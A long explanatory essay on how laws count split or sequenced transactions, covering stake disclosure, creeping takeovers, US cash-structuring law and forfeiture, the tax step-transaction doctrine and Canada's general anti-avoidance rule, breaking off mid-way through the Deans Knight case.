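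Legislators closed the gap by adding cash-settled contracts to the shares an investor owns when calculating its stake. French law has done this since October 2012, and a 2013 EU directive requires it across the Union. An investor with 4% in shares and swaps on another 4% now has to disclose 8%, regardless of what it plans to do when the swaps end.

The reform came too late to help Hermès. The family instead committed just over half the shares to a new holding company, which made a takeover impossible without the family's consent. LVMH kept buying and reached a stake of about 23%. In a 2014 settlement, it agreed to distribute its Hermès shares to its own shareholders and to buy no more for five years.

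### Limits on creeping takeovers

Disclosure rules let shareholders see that a stake is growing but don't stop it from growing. Many countries therefore have a second threshold, above which an investor must offer to buy everyone else's shares. In Britain and France it is 30%. The offer usually has to match the highest price the investor paid in the previous year, so the remaining shareholders can sell on the same terms as those who sold earlier.

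An investor already above the threshold might then move towards a majority in small steps, which lawyers call a *creeping takeover*. Britain's Takeover Code requires an offer after any increase by an investor holding between 30% and 50%. France allows an increase of up to one percentage point in twelve months without one. Australia has a lower threshold of 20%, but lets an investor who has held at least 19% for six months add three points every six months.

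Under these allowances, an Australian investor can go from 20% to a majority in about five years without making an offer to all shareholders, while a French investor starting at 30% would need about twenty. Both rules limit how fast a stake grows but not how large it gets, so they only delay a patient buyer. They also let a large shareholder make a very small purchase without having to bid for the whole company. Britain requires a bid even then, in order to stop creeping altogether.

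## Cash deposits and the offence of splitting

Banks in the United States add up cash transactions over a much shorter period than competition authorities add up takeovers. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 lets the Treasury demand reports on large cash transactions, and a bank must file a *currency transaction report* when a customer pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash. The customer can still make the deposit and commits no offence by doing so. But tax inspectors can read the report, which gives some people a reason to stay below the threshold.

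The counting rule, 31 CFR 1010.313, covers one business day. Its current text, eCFR's *Aggregation*, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are made by or for the same person and that either the cash paid in or the cash paid out totals more than $10,000. All the bank's domestic branches count as one bank, and a deposit made at night or over a weekend counts on the next business day. Cash paid in and cash paid out are totaled separately, so a customer who deposits $9,000 in the morning and withdraws $9,000 in the afternoon triggers no report.

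The duty to report depends on what the bank knows, which the general formula for aggregation rules does not include. When two employees of a restaurant each deposit $6,000 of its takings at different branches on the same day, the bank has to file a report only if it knows that both deposits are for the restaurant. A ruling by FinCEN, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, applies the same test to a customer with several accounts. Another FinCEN ruling concerns a money-transfer company whose customer gave cash to two of its agents on one day. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the company knew about both, and the regulation refers to the institution's knowledge.

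Casinos can less easily plead ignorance, because their version of the rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Aggregation*, treats a casino as knowing whatever any employee learns on the job, including from the casino's records. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports relating to currency in excess of $10,000* (2013) requires ordinary businesses that take cash to add up "related transactions".

### The case for punishing the splitting

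A longer window would close part of the gap but require far more reports. If banks counted over a year instead of a day, many small shops would pass $10,000 within weeks, and every later deposit would need a report. A customer could still use a second bank, unless banks pooled their records of everyone's cash. Banks also cannot distinguish a drug dealer's takings from a grocer's of the same size by counting deposits over any period.

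Congress therefore kept the daily count and in 1986 made it a crime to exploit its limits deliberately. The offence, set out in section 5324 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, requires a "purpose of evading" the reporting rules. The offence adds no paperwork for people who deposit small sums for other reasons. Tax law also looks at the purpose of a series of steps, but usually to work out what someone owes. The maximum sentence for structuring is five years in prison, according to the legal reference site FindLaw. It rises to ten if the offender is breaking another federal law at the same time or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

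The offence reaches most of what the count misses:

| What the customer does | Currency report? | Offence, if the purpose is to avoid a report? |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits $6,000 and $5,000 at two branches of one bank on the same day | Yes, if the bank knows | Yes |
| Deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday | No | Yes |
| Deposits $9,000 at each of two banks on the same day | No | Yes |
| Deposits $500 on each of four days | No | No, because a single deposit of $2,000 needs no report |

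Before 1986, prosecutors had to rely on general laws against concealing facts from the government. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) describes an earlier case in which a man used about $185,200 in cash to buy about 21 cashier's cheques, which are drawn on a bank's own funds. Each was for less than $10,000, and he gave several names, some of them false. An appeal court accepted the charge of concealment. Other appeal courts at the time rejected such charges, some because customers had no legal duty to avoid splitting their transactions.

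### *Ratzlaf v. United States*

Waldemar Ratzlaf's case began on 20 October 1988, when he lost $160,000 at blackjack in a casino in Reno, Nevada. The casino gave him a week to pay. He came back with $100,000 in cash and asked the casino not to file a written report. An official explained that the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000, but could accept a cashier's cheque for the full debt without a report. The casino then lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks.

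The banks told him that they had to report large cash transactions too, so he bought eight cheques for $9,500 each, every one from a different bank, and used them to pay off $76,000 of the debt. At some banks he and his wife each tried to buy a cheque, but cancelled when they learned that this would lead to a report. A few weeks later he gave three other people cash to buy more cheques.

Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the money to avoid the reports. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict Ratzlaf even if he didn't know that splitting was illegal. The jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to prison and a fine. Ten of the eleven federal appeal courts that had considered the question agreed with the judge's reading.

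The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. At the time, the penalty clause applied only to a person "willfully violating" the law. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, reasoned that the offence already required an intent to evade reports, so "willfully" had to add a further requirement, that the defendant knew the splitting was unlawful. She added that lower courts had read the word that way for other duties in the same part of the law, and that any doubt had to favour the defendant.

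She also denied that splitting cash is obviously wrong. A small business owner might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Someone else might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide money from a former spouse. People split other transactions lawfully. In the 1860s a debtor could avoid a stamp duty on cheques of $20 or more by writing two cheques for $10, and many taxpayers in Ginsburg's day gave $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next morning to stay within the yearly limit on gifts.

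Justice Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, relied on the principle that ignorance of the law is no excuse. He thought the majority had misread the earlier cases because, in this offence, the duty to report belongs to the bank rather than the customer. A traveller who knows that he must declare $10,000 at the border also knows that it is illegal not to, but a bank customer may know of the bank's duty to report without knowing that the law forbids him to get round it. According to Blackmun, the law had only ever required knowledge of the duty to report.

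He also rejected the comparison with tax. He argued that lawful avoidance is an established part of the tax system, whereas someone who splits a cash deposit deprives the government of all the information the report is meant to provide. He added that proof that defendants knew of the offence would be difficult or impossible to find in most cases. Ginsburg replied that juries could infer that knowledge from what defendants did.

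After the ruling, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had generally not collected evidence that defendants knew splitting was illegal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors. The ruling also applied to past convictions, so people already convicted filed large numbers of petitions. In September 1994, eight months after the ruling, Congress removed the wilfulness requirement for structuring. Since then, prosecutors have had to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the report.

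Congress thereby confirmed Blackmun's view of its intent but did nothing to protect the business owner in Ginsburg's example. Blackmun had called her case extreme and doubted that the offence covered her, but the government's lawyers had conceded at the hearing that their reading allowed them to prosecute her unless she had a special exemption.

### Reports on suspicious patterns

Banks must also file a *suspicious activity report* when they suspect money laundering, tax evasion or another crime, including an attempt to avoid currency reports, even if the customer never exceeds the daily count. The minimum amount is $5,000 or $25,000, depending on the suspected violation and whether the bank can identify a suspect, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. There is no minimum for wrongdoing by bank insiders.

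These reports have no fixed lookback window or definition of the accountable actor. A bank can report three deposits of $9,000 in one week, or ten deposits over two months by a man and his cousins, if the pattern looks deliberate. Staff can also report behaviour that adding up deposits would not reveal, such as a customer taking back some of his cash when he hears that the amount requires a form. The bank must keep the report secret from the customer, so he doesn't learn which behaviour prompted it.

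This flexibility depends on the judgement of bank staff, who see only their own bank's records and can't be sure what the customer intends. Honest customers far outnumber launderers, so even careful staff will report many innocent people. A report is therefore weak evidence of a crime, though it is a reasonable basis for asking questions.

### Seizures from people with legal incomes

Federal agents often seized the money before asking questions about it. The structuring law allowed *civil forfeiture*, in which the government takes property without having to convict its owner. Agents needed probable cause to get a seizure warrant. To keep the money, the government had to show that a violation was more likely than not. Most cases came from task forces and review teams that searched banks' reports for suspects.

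TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a review by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, examined how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used this power. The auditors drew a random sample from 431 investigations in fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had seized assets mainly for structuring. After they dropped a few unsuitable cases, 301 remained, and they could classify the source and use of the money in 278. In 252 of those (91%), they found no evidence that the money came from a crime or was used in one, apart from the alleged structuring.

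The IRS established tax violations in 21 of those 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case. Most of the owners in the legal-source cases ran businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants, shops and petrol stations.

Agents relied mainly on the pattern of transactions. Only six of the 235 cases with usable documents on probable cause contained evidence that agents had drawn on an interview with the owner before the seizure. In 87 of the cases, the bank had filed a currency report anyway, because the customer had made several transactions on one day that together exceeded $10,000. The government therefore already had some of the information it accused these owners of trying to withhold. TIGTA notes that such customers generally don't know about these reports.

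When agents did interview owners, 54 of 229 gave explanations that the auditors considered reasonable, such as an insurance policy that limited how much cash they could handle. In 43 of these cases, the auditors found no evidence that the agents had taken the explanation into account.

Many of the owners had probably still committed the offence. In 141 of the 229 interviews, the owner knew that cash above $10,000 required some kind of form and admitted keeping transactions below that amount. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* quotes a letter in which Richard Weber, then head of criminal investigation at the IRS, defended the programme by pointing out that the law does not distinguish between legal and illegal sources of money. The sample also can't show that all 231 owners had paid their taxes, since the IRS generally hadn't referred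 such cases for audit, and the auditors thought some of the patterns might indicate tax avoidance.

Even so, the review is strong evidence against the way the IRS enforced the offence. Congress had meant it to be used against money launderers, but agents used it mostly against people they had no evidence had committed any other crime. The typical target seems to have been much like the business owner whom Blackmun called an extreme case.

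The procedure gave officials little reason to be selective. Some prosecutors' offices favoured a "quick hit", a fast seizure followed by a negotiated settlement. Agencies that helped with a case could ask for up to 80% of the forfeited money. Of the 252 owners whose money came from legal sources, only one took her case to a judge's decision, and she won because the government had filed its complaint too late.

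In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing legally earned money for structuring alone, unless the circumstances were exceptional. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring, already declining, fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in fiscal 2015. The IRS later sent about 1,861 letters telling owners how to ask for their money back.

Members of both parties wanted a statute because a new agency head can change a policy. Money Laundering News (2017) describes one of their bills, the RESPECT Act. Congress adopted the bill's main limit in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, which lets the IRS seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or someone structured it to conceal a different crime. An owner can also demand a prompt hearing, and the IRS must return the money unless a court finds probable cause. The limit on seizures binds only the IRS and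 does not change the offence, so prosecutors can still charge someone who splits legally earned cash to avoid a report.

### Lower thresholds at the border, higher ones elsewhere

A lower threshold makes splitting more tedious, but it also gives more people a reason to split, because fewer sums are already below it.

Since early 2025 FinCEN has issued temporary orders that lower the reporting threshold for some money services businesses near the Mexican border, such as cheque cashers, currency exchanges and money-transfer firms. The first order required reports on cash transactions above $200. In September 2025 FinCEN replaced it with one that starts at $1,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Border Bucks Beware*. The March 2026 version covered parts of Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas, according to Mondaq.

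FinCEN renewed the order in September 2026 until 1 March 2027. The National Law Review lists the areas of Texas and New Mexico that the order covers. Businesses there must report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000, and the usual rules still apply above $10,000.

A customer sending $9,000 in cash had no reason to split it under the national threshold. In El Paso he now has one, and he could stay below the new threshold by making ten payments of $900 on different days. He could also use a bank or drive to a county outside the order. Someone with $90,000 would need at least 91 payments instead of nine, and each extra payment gives a clerk another chance to notice him.

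The structuring offence also applies at the lower threshold, because the U.S. Code forbids splitting transactions to evade reports that such an order requires. Dividing $2,000 into four payments of $500 can therefore be a crime at a money-transfer shop in El Paso, though it is lawful in most of the country. FinCEN encourages businesses to file voluntary suspicious activity reports on customers who seem to be staying below $1,000.

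The Treasury is considering higher thresholds nationwide. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September 2026 that it was working on increases that would consider how long a bank has known a customer. PYMNTS reported that he gave no figures or timetable. In July, Roland (2026) reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* that FinCEN's director also thought an increase was possible, although a related rule proposal did not include one.

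Much of the pressure comes from the cost of compliance. House Republicans put the cost of the Bank Secrecy Act to the financial sector at $59 billion a year in a June letter, according to Orrick (2026). Another argument is inflation. Anthony, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that $10,000 would have bought two Corvettes when the government first set the threshold. Consumer prices have risen roughly eightfold since the early 1970s, so the threshold has fallen far in real terms without any decision to lower it.

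If the Treasury chose $30,000, for instance, a shopkeeper with $27,000 would no longer have a reason to split it, or risk a structuring charge if she did. But a launderer with $90,000 would need three deposits instead of nine, and the government would lose its automatic reports on single deposits between the old threshold and the new one. Linking the threshold to the length of the customer relationship would also give launderers a reason to recruit people with old accounts, or to buy businesses that have them.

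In November 2026 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve also withdrew a 2020 proposal to cut the threshold for keeping records of certain transfers from $3,000 to $250, as The Block's *US Treasury walks back crypto surveillance 'travel rule' proposal* (2026) reported. FinCEN had argued that criminals were increasingly using smaller transactions. The withdrawal doesn't affect cash reports.

The Treasury may raise the minimum for suspicious activity reports too. Banks must now report suspected structuring from $5,000, so outside the border areas every sum worth splitting is large enough to require a report. If the minimum rose above the $10,000 currency threshold, to $15,000 for example, a customer could deposit $12,000 in two halves on different days, and the bank would not have to report either the cash or the suspected structuring.

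## Judging a series of steps as one act in tax law

A tax court can look back over a finished series of steps, decide what it amounted to, and tax that.

The main advantage of judging the steps together is that nobody has to predict how people will divide a transaction. Legislators usually fix a counting rule only after someone has used a gap in it, as LVMH did in France, but a tax court can rule against the first taxpayer who uses a gap. The court also sees ordinary steps, such as founding a company or exchanging shares, together with the later steps that explain them.

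### *Gregory v. Helvering*

The American approach goes back to the Supreme Court's decision in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned all of the United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. In 1928 she wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United had handed her the shares, she would have owed tax on a dividend. But the law let shareholders receive stock without immediate tax in a "reorganization". The legal definition of a reorganization included any transfer of assets between companies that left the first company or its shareholders in control of the second.

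On 18 September Gregory set up a new company, Averill. Three days later United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all its own shares to her. On 24 September Averill, which had done no other business, dissolved and gave her the Monitor shares. She immediately sold them for $133,333.33 and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88, which meant a much smaller tax bill than a dividend would have.

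Gregory argued that she had met every condition in the definition. The Court accepted that people may arrange their affairs to reduce their taxes, and that a wish to save tax doesn't disqualify a genuine reorganization. But it read the law as covering only the reorganization of a business, and Gregory's transactions had not reorganized one. Averill's only function was to transfer shares to Gregory, so she owed tax as if United had paid her a dividend.

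Congress would have had trouble preventing this with a precise rule. If it had required new companies to last at least 30 days, the next taxpayer could have complied by keeping hers for 31 days.

### Three tests for combining steps

Later courts developed the *step-transaction doctrine*, which lets them treat formally separate steps as one transaction. The Tax Adviser's *Step transaction doctrine* quotes a Tax Court passage that describes the typical case as a journey from A to D with unnecessary stops at B and C, which the taxpayer makes only to change the tax. Courts have used three tests to decide which steps belong together.

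Under the *binding-commitment test*, steps count as one only if someone was legally bound to take the later steps at the time of the first. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this test in *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968). A telephone company, Pacific, had moved part of its business into a new company. It offered its shareholders about 57% of the new company's shares in 1961 and the rest in 1963. The shareholders could get a tax exemption only if Pacific distributed at least 80%, so they argued that the two distributions were one. The Court disagreed because Pacific had made no binding commitment in 1961 to distribute the rest. It had only told shareholders that it expected to do so within about three years. Because income tax is calculated year by year, the Court did not want the tax on a 1961 transaction to depend on events that might never happen.

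Under the *mutual-interdependence test*, a court considers whether the first step would have been pointless without the others. In *Robert A. Penrod, et al. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1987), the U.S. Tax Court sets out all three tests and calls this one a variation of the third, because a judge may have to work out what the parties hoped to achieve.

That third test, the *end-result test*, combines steps if the parties intended from the outset to take them all in order to reach the final result. The Court of Claims defended it best in *King Enterprises, Inc. v. the United States* (1969). In September 1959 the juice company Minute Maid bought an instant-coffee maker, Tenco, from its shareholders for cash, promissory notes and Minute Maid shares. It merged Tenco into itself the following spring. King Enterprises, one of the Tenco shareholders, wanted the court to treat the purchase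 and the merger as a single reorganization, because it would then owe no immediate tax on the $541,717 worth of Minute Maid shares it had received. The government objected that nobody had been bound to carry out the merger. The court replied that the doctrine would be useless if it applied only to binding commitments, since taxpayers could escape it by not making any. It inferred from Minute Maid's earlier plans to merge its subsidiaries, and from the tax savings available, that the company had intended the merger all along.

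To see where the tests give different results, suppose a country taxes land sales at 20% of the price but exempts any sale for $100,000 or less. An owner sells a site to one buyer as three plots, for $90,000 each, in January, April and July. The owner owes no tax if these count as three sales, but $54,000 if they count as one sale for $270,000.

| What the parties did in January | Binding commitment | Interdependence | End result |
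|---|---|---|---|
| Signed a contract for all three plots, because the buyer's warehouse needs the whole site | One sale | One sale | One sale |
| Planned all three sales for the warehouse, but signed only for the first plot | Three sales | One sale | One sale |
| Planned all three sales, but signed only for the first plot, and the buyer can farm each plot separately | Three sales | Three sales | One sale |
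| Planned only the first sale, and the buyer came back later for more | Three sales | Three sales | Three sales |

The parties in the second row avoid the binding-commitment test by not signing a contract, but the buyer then risks ending up with only a third of a warehouse site if the owner changes his mind in March. Strangers might well prefer to sign the contract and pay the tax. Gregory faced no such risk because she controlled every company involved. The test therefore works worst when one person controls all the parties, which is also when artificial steps are easiest to arrange.

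Missouri Southern State University's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner* describes a real land case that resembles the third row. An Iowa family's company sold three parcels to a buyer, TPL, at reduced prices and claimed charitable deductions. The tax authorities wanted to treat the sales as one. The Tax Court allowed the deductions because TPL was not obligated to buy all the parcels and could exercise each of its three options separately, depending on how much money Congress provided.

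### Two sales to McDonald's

Two similar restaurant deals show how much can depend on intention. In each, a group of franchise owners merged their companies into McDonald's for its shares, then sold nearly all of those shares within eight months. The owners could defer tax on the merger only if they kept a real stake in the combined business. If the merger and the share sale were one transaction, they had in effect sold their restaurants for cash.

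The first group had always wanted cash, but McDonald's preferred to pay in shares for accounting reasons, and talks in 1968 broke down over this. In 1973 the owners accepted shares after McDonald's agreed to include them in a planned public registration, which would let the owners sell. They sold six months after the merger. In 1982 an appeal court treated the merger and the sale as one transaction, reasoning that the owners wouldn't have agreed to the merger without a way to sell the shares.

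The second group, the Penrods, owned 16 restaurants in Florida. The U.S. Tax Court treated their steps as separate because it believed that their leader, Jack Penrod, had meant to keep his shares when he received them in May 1975. He had never asked for cash. He could have demanded registration of the shares in August but didn't, and in October he arranged a loan on the assumption that he would keep about $2 million worth of McDonald's stock. The evidence against him included that he had incorporated a rival burger chain the day after the merger and that the family sold 90% of its shares in January 1976.

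The results are defensible, but anyone advising the Penrods in 1975 would have struggled to predict the outcome of their case. The decision came twelve years after the merger and depended on what one man had intended at the time.

In the first case, McDonald's wanted the court to combine the steps, because together they would count as a purchase and give the restaurants a higher tax value. The tax authorities wanted the steps kept separate. As in *King Enterprises*, the doctrine helped the taxpayer, so it isn't simply a way for the government to collect more tax.

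### From *Ramsay* to the purpose of the statute

British judges were slower to look at a series as a whole. They began with *Ramsay v Inland Revenue Commissioners* (1981), in which a farming company had made a taxable gain of nearly £188,000 and bought a ready-made scheme to cancel it. The scheme was designed to produce a gain on a loan, which the company claimed was exempt from tax, and a matching loss on some shares, which it deducted from its taxable gain. Because the two offset each other, the company lost only the fees it paid for the scheme. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, looked at the scheme as a whole and found neither a gain nor a loss.

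*Furniss v Dawson* (1984) extended this to steps that had lasting effects. The Dawson family wanted to sell their companies to a buyer for £152,000. They first exchanged their shares for shares in a new Isle of Man company, which sold the family's companies to the buyer the same day. This arrangement would have postponed the tax. Unlike the steps in the *Ramsay* scheme, these did not cancel out, because the new company received and kept the money. Lord Brightman nevertheless ignored the exchange for tax purposes. He set two conditions for doing so. The parties must have planned the series in advance as a single whole, and the inserted step must have no business purpose apart from avoiding tax.

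This came close to the American end-result test, but the House of Lords soon limited it in *Craven v White* (1988). The owners had made a similar exchange of shares while still unsure whether a sale would go ahead, and the Lords refused by three votes to two to combine the steps. Most of the majority would combine steps only if, at the time of the first, there was no practical likelihood that the rest would not follow.

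That gave tax planners a reason to add uncertainty. In *Scottish Provident* (2004), an insurer and a bank had set an option's price to leave a small but real chance that the planned steps would not all happen. The House of Lords ignored the risk because the parties had added it for no commercial reason and had expected the plan to succeed.

On the same day, it decided *Barclays Mercantile v Mawson* (2004) in the taxpayer's favour. A Barclays company had bought a gas pipeline for about £91 million and leased it back to the seller, and the purchase money had moved in a circle through a series of deposits. The judges allowed a tax deduction because the statute required only that the buyer had spent money on equipment for its leasing business, whatever the seller did with the money. They said that *Ramsay* had not created a special doctrine for tax, and that the question was whether the statute,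 read for its purpose, applied to the facts, viewed realistically.

This later view returns British law to a question like the one in *Gregory*. An artificial step can count if the statute is concerned only with form, but not if it is concerned with real gains, losses or payments. The UK Supreme Court used this reasoning in 2016 to tax bankers' bonuses paid in specially designed shares. The later view is more principled than Lord Brightman's two conditions, but harder to use as a checklist, because the answer may change from one section of the tax code to the next.

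### What courts will not do to the steps

Courts combine or ignore steps, but they are reluctant to invent steps that never happened. The usual American example is *Esmark v. Commissioner* (1988). Mobil acquired a subsidiary of the conglomerate Esmark by buying Esmark shares from the public and exchanging them with Esmark for the subsidiary. The tax authorities wanted to treat this as if Esmark had sold the subsidiary for cash and used the money to buy back its own shares. The disputed gain was about $452.7 million, according to the opinion published by Tax Notes. The Tax Court refused because Esmark had never made the cash sale and Mobil had actually bought the shares.

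This limit protects taxpayers who choose the cheaper of two real routes. In the land example, the tax authorities could treat three sales of plots as one sale of the whole site, but they couldn't tax the owner as if he had built and sold the warehouse.

A real business reason can also keep a step from being disregarded. If the Dawsons had needed the Isle of Man company to run a business or bring in an investor, Lord Brightman's second condition would not have been met. American courts are less consistent about this. In a 1991 case reproduced by Tax Notes, a company argued that the business purposes of its transaction ruled out the step-transaction doctrine, but the appeal court applied it anyway. That seems right if the purpose explains only the final result, since a company may have a good business reason to sell a subsidiary but only a tax reason to do it in four steps.

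American judges have other doctrines for artificial transactions, and they sometimes mix them up. The *economic-substance doctrine* denies a tax benefit when a transaction changes nothing except the tax or has no other substantial purpose. In 2023 the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the federal claims court, considered a loss deduction that the IRS had refused. Tax Notes' *Federal Circuit Vacates Decision in Loss Deduction Dispute* reports that the IRS had combined several steps and treated them as a sale between related parties, on which the law allows no loss. The claims court had ruled against the taxpayer, but the Federal Circuit found that it had blended the economic-substance and step-transaction doctrines, according to Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Holds That Court of Federal Claims Conflated the Step Transaction*. The Federal Circuit threw out the decision because a judge who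 can combine parts of both tests can reach almost any result.

### Liberty Global and the newest decisions

*Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026) is the most important recent ruling on which steps a court should judge together. It comes from the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado and five nearby states. Liberty Global, a US telecommunications group with a British parent, owned most of a Belgian company through subsidiaries and planned to sell this stake to the parent at a gain of $2.4 billion.

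US law would treat the gain as a dividend to the extent that the Belgian company had accumulated earnings, and would let the group deduct that dividend. In the first three steps of a plan called Project Soy, the group created $4.8 billion of such earnings by rearranging shares and debts among its own companies. Normally the group would have owed tax on these earnings, but that tax applied only to groups that still owned the foreign company on the last day of its tax year. So in the fourth step, Liberty Global sold the stake on 28 December 2018. The new earnings were not taxed, and they let the group deduct the whole gain. The group then sued for a refund of about $110 million.

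The Treasury had tried to close the gap with a specific regulation, issued in 2019 and retroactive to the start of 2018. The trial court found it invalid because the Treasury had skipped the public consultation that the law requires. The same court then rejected the deduction under the economic-substance doctrine, which Congress had put into a statute in 2010.

Liberty Global admitted that the first three steps had no substantial purpose apart from tax and did not meaningfully change its economic position. It argued that it had followed the tax code literally, using basic transactions such as choosing a company's legal form, which it said the doctrine did not cover. The appeal court rejected this argument by two votes to one in April 2026. The statute defines a transaction to include a series of transactions, and Liberty Global had completed all four steps within four days as part of one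 plan. The majority warned that otherwise lawyers would protect any scheme by including a few basic transactions.

Judge Eid, dissenting, thought the doctrine was relevant only where a tax provision's wording depends on economic reality or motive, and wanted to examine each step separately. She pointed out that the government would have taxed the new earnings as real if the sale had taken place on 31 December, so it could hardly call them artificial on the 28th. This is a good reply to the claim that the earnings were artificial, but it doesn't explain why Congress would have wanted the deduction to apply to earnings that escaped the accompanying tax. Liberty Global didn't claim that Congress had wanted this.

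In an August order in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026), the full Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the case, with three judges dissenting. In the states that circuit covers, a company now can't defend an integrated plan by showing that each step is ordinary and complies with the tax code. The ruling did not change the three step-transaction tests, because the government raised that doctrine only as an alternative argument and the court never reached it. The ruling also conflicts somewhat with *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), in which the Tax Court held that judges must decide whether the economic-substance doctrine is relevant before applying its two-part test.

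Bloomberg Law's *Tax Bill of $80 Million for Transferee Scheme Upheld by Court* (2026) reports another appeal, in which the Federal Circuit in May 2026 upheld a ruling that a family's trusts owed nearly $80 million in tax, penalties and interest. The trusts had sold stock in two companies to an intermediary, which later used a tax shelter that generates artificial losses. A seller can therefore owe money because of what the buyer does later, at least when the sale is part of an arrangement to avoid tax.

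### Whether taxpayers can plan

Businesses object that they can't know their tax bill if a court may later regroup their transactions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief rehearing Liberty Global v. United States* repeats Judge Eid's complaint that the Liberty Global ruling gives the government a "blank check" to attack transactions it dislikes. Another business group objected to a lack of fair notice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global*. A company that relies in good faith on the wording of the code may face a penalty regardless of fault. The penalty for transactions without economic substance is 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the relevant facts. The law firm Davis Polk, in *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court economic substance doctrine*, also criticised the ruling for giving little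 guidance.

Liberty Global had plenty of warning. Its advisers described the plan as exploiting a "mismatch" in the law, drafted sixteen versions of it, and told executives that the Treasury might still issue a retroactive rule covering it. The company took a calculated risk, and it probably would not have taken the plan's first three steps without the fourth. A company can largely avoid that risk by leaving out steps that serve only to reduce tax.

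The objection is stronger for people like the Penrods, who had business reasons for every step and whose tax depended on when they decided to sell. The binding-commitment test would have given them a clear answer, which is its main attraction, but courts have seldom applied it, according to The Tax Adviser.

An advance ruling can sometimes remove the doubt. Minute Maid asked the tax authorities in January 1960 how they would value Tenco's assets after the merger, and got an answer in just over seven weeks. The Penrods' lawyers drafted a similar request in 1975 but never sent it, because McDonald's did not want to wait. The IRS now declines to rule in advance on whether the economic-substance doctrine applies to a transaction, which was the question that decided *Liberty Global*. That policy makes sense for schemes like Project Soy, whose designers would use each refusal to improve the next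 version, but it also means that companies with ordinary business reasons for their transactions have to rely on their lawyers' opinions.

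## General anti-avoidance rules behind precise limits

American judges developed the step-transaction tests, but many other countries have given their courts a similar power by statute, through a *general anti-avoidance rule* (GAAR). A GAAR lets the tax authority refuse a tax benefit when a taxpayer has followed the words of the law but defeated its purpose. The precise rules stay in force, and most taxpayers never have to think about the GAAR.

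A typical GAAR has four elements. The first two are a tax benefit, such as a lower bill or a larger refund, and an arrangement that produced it, which can be a single transaction or a series. The third is a purpose test, which the arrangement fails if its aim was to get the benefit. The fourth is a conflict between the result and the object of the provisions the taxpayer used. Without this element, the rule would also catch someone who pays into a pension to reduce his tax, which is what the legislature wanted him to do.

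### Canada's section 245

Canada adopted its general anti-avoidance rule in 1988, after years of closing gaps one at a time. The Supreme Court of Canada said in *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023) that each fix made the tax code more complicated and gave planners new gaps to exploit. According to an account the court cites, a C$1.2 billion shortfall in corporate tax revenue in 1985–86 resulted largely from companies' unexpected use of old losses.

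Canada's general anti-avoidance rule is section 245 of the *Income Tax Act*. A court looks first for a tax benefit, then for an *avoidance transaction*, meaning one with a tax purpose, and finally for a misuse or abuse of the provisions behind the benefit. One avoidance transaction is enough to bring a whole series under the rule. The tax authority can then disallow a deduction, attribute income to someone else or reclassify a payment. It doesn't have to invent steps that never happened, which the US Tax Court refused to do in *Esmark*.

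Parliament strengthened the rule in 2024. Previously, it did not apply to a transaction whose primary purpose was something other than tax. It can now apply if the tax benefit was one of the transaction's main purposes. For example, it could now apply to a company that moves its head office mostly for cheaper rent but also for a large deduction. The government would still have to prove an abuse to deny the deduction.

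The amendments also provide that a serious lack of economic substance tends to indicate abuse, though it isn't conclusive. Signs that a transaction lacks substance include money that moves in a circle and an expected tax benefit larger than the expected non-tax return.

Before 2024, a taxpayer in Canada who lost a case under the general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) usually lost only the tax benefit, according to the law firm site TaxPage (2026). Such a taxpayer now also owes a penalty of 25% of the extra tax, unless he disclosed the transaction under the country's reporting rules or can show that he reasonably relied on official guidance or a court decision about a nearly identical transaction.

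### *Deans Knight v. Canada*

The Supreme Court decided *Deans Knight* under the older text. A Canadian company can deduct past losses from its profits for up to 20 years. If someone acquires control of the company, it keeps this right only if it continues the same or a similar business. Control normally means owning enough shares to elect most of the board.

Forbes Medi-Tech, a struggling drug research company, had about C$90 million in unused losses and other tax deductions and credits at the end of 2007. It had no profits to set them against. Its finance chief told the board that a buyer might pay about four cents on the dollar for them. A venture capital firm called Matco then helped to arrange a sale in several steps:

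1. Forbes's shareholders exchanged their shares for shares in a new parent company, Newco.
2. Forbes transferred its assets and liabilities to Newco, which left it with little more than its tax deductions.
3. Matco paid about C$3 million for a loan note that it could convert into 35% of Forbes's votes and 79% of its equity.
4. Matco guaranteed Newco at least C$800,000 for the other 65% of the votes. Newco could keep the shares and still collect the money, so Matco had no right to a majority.
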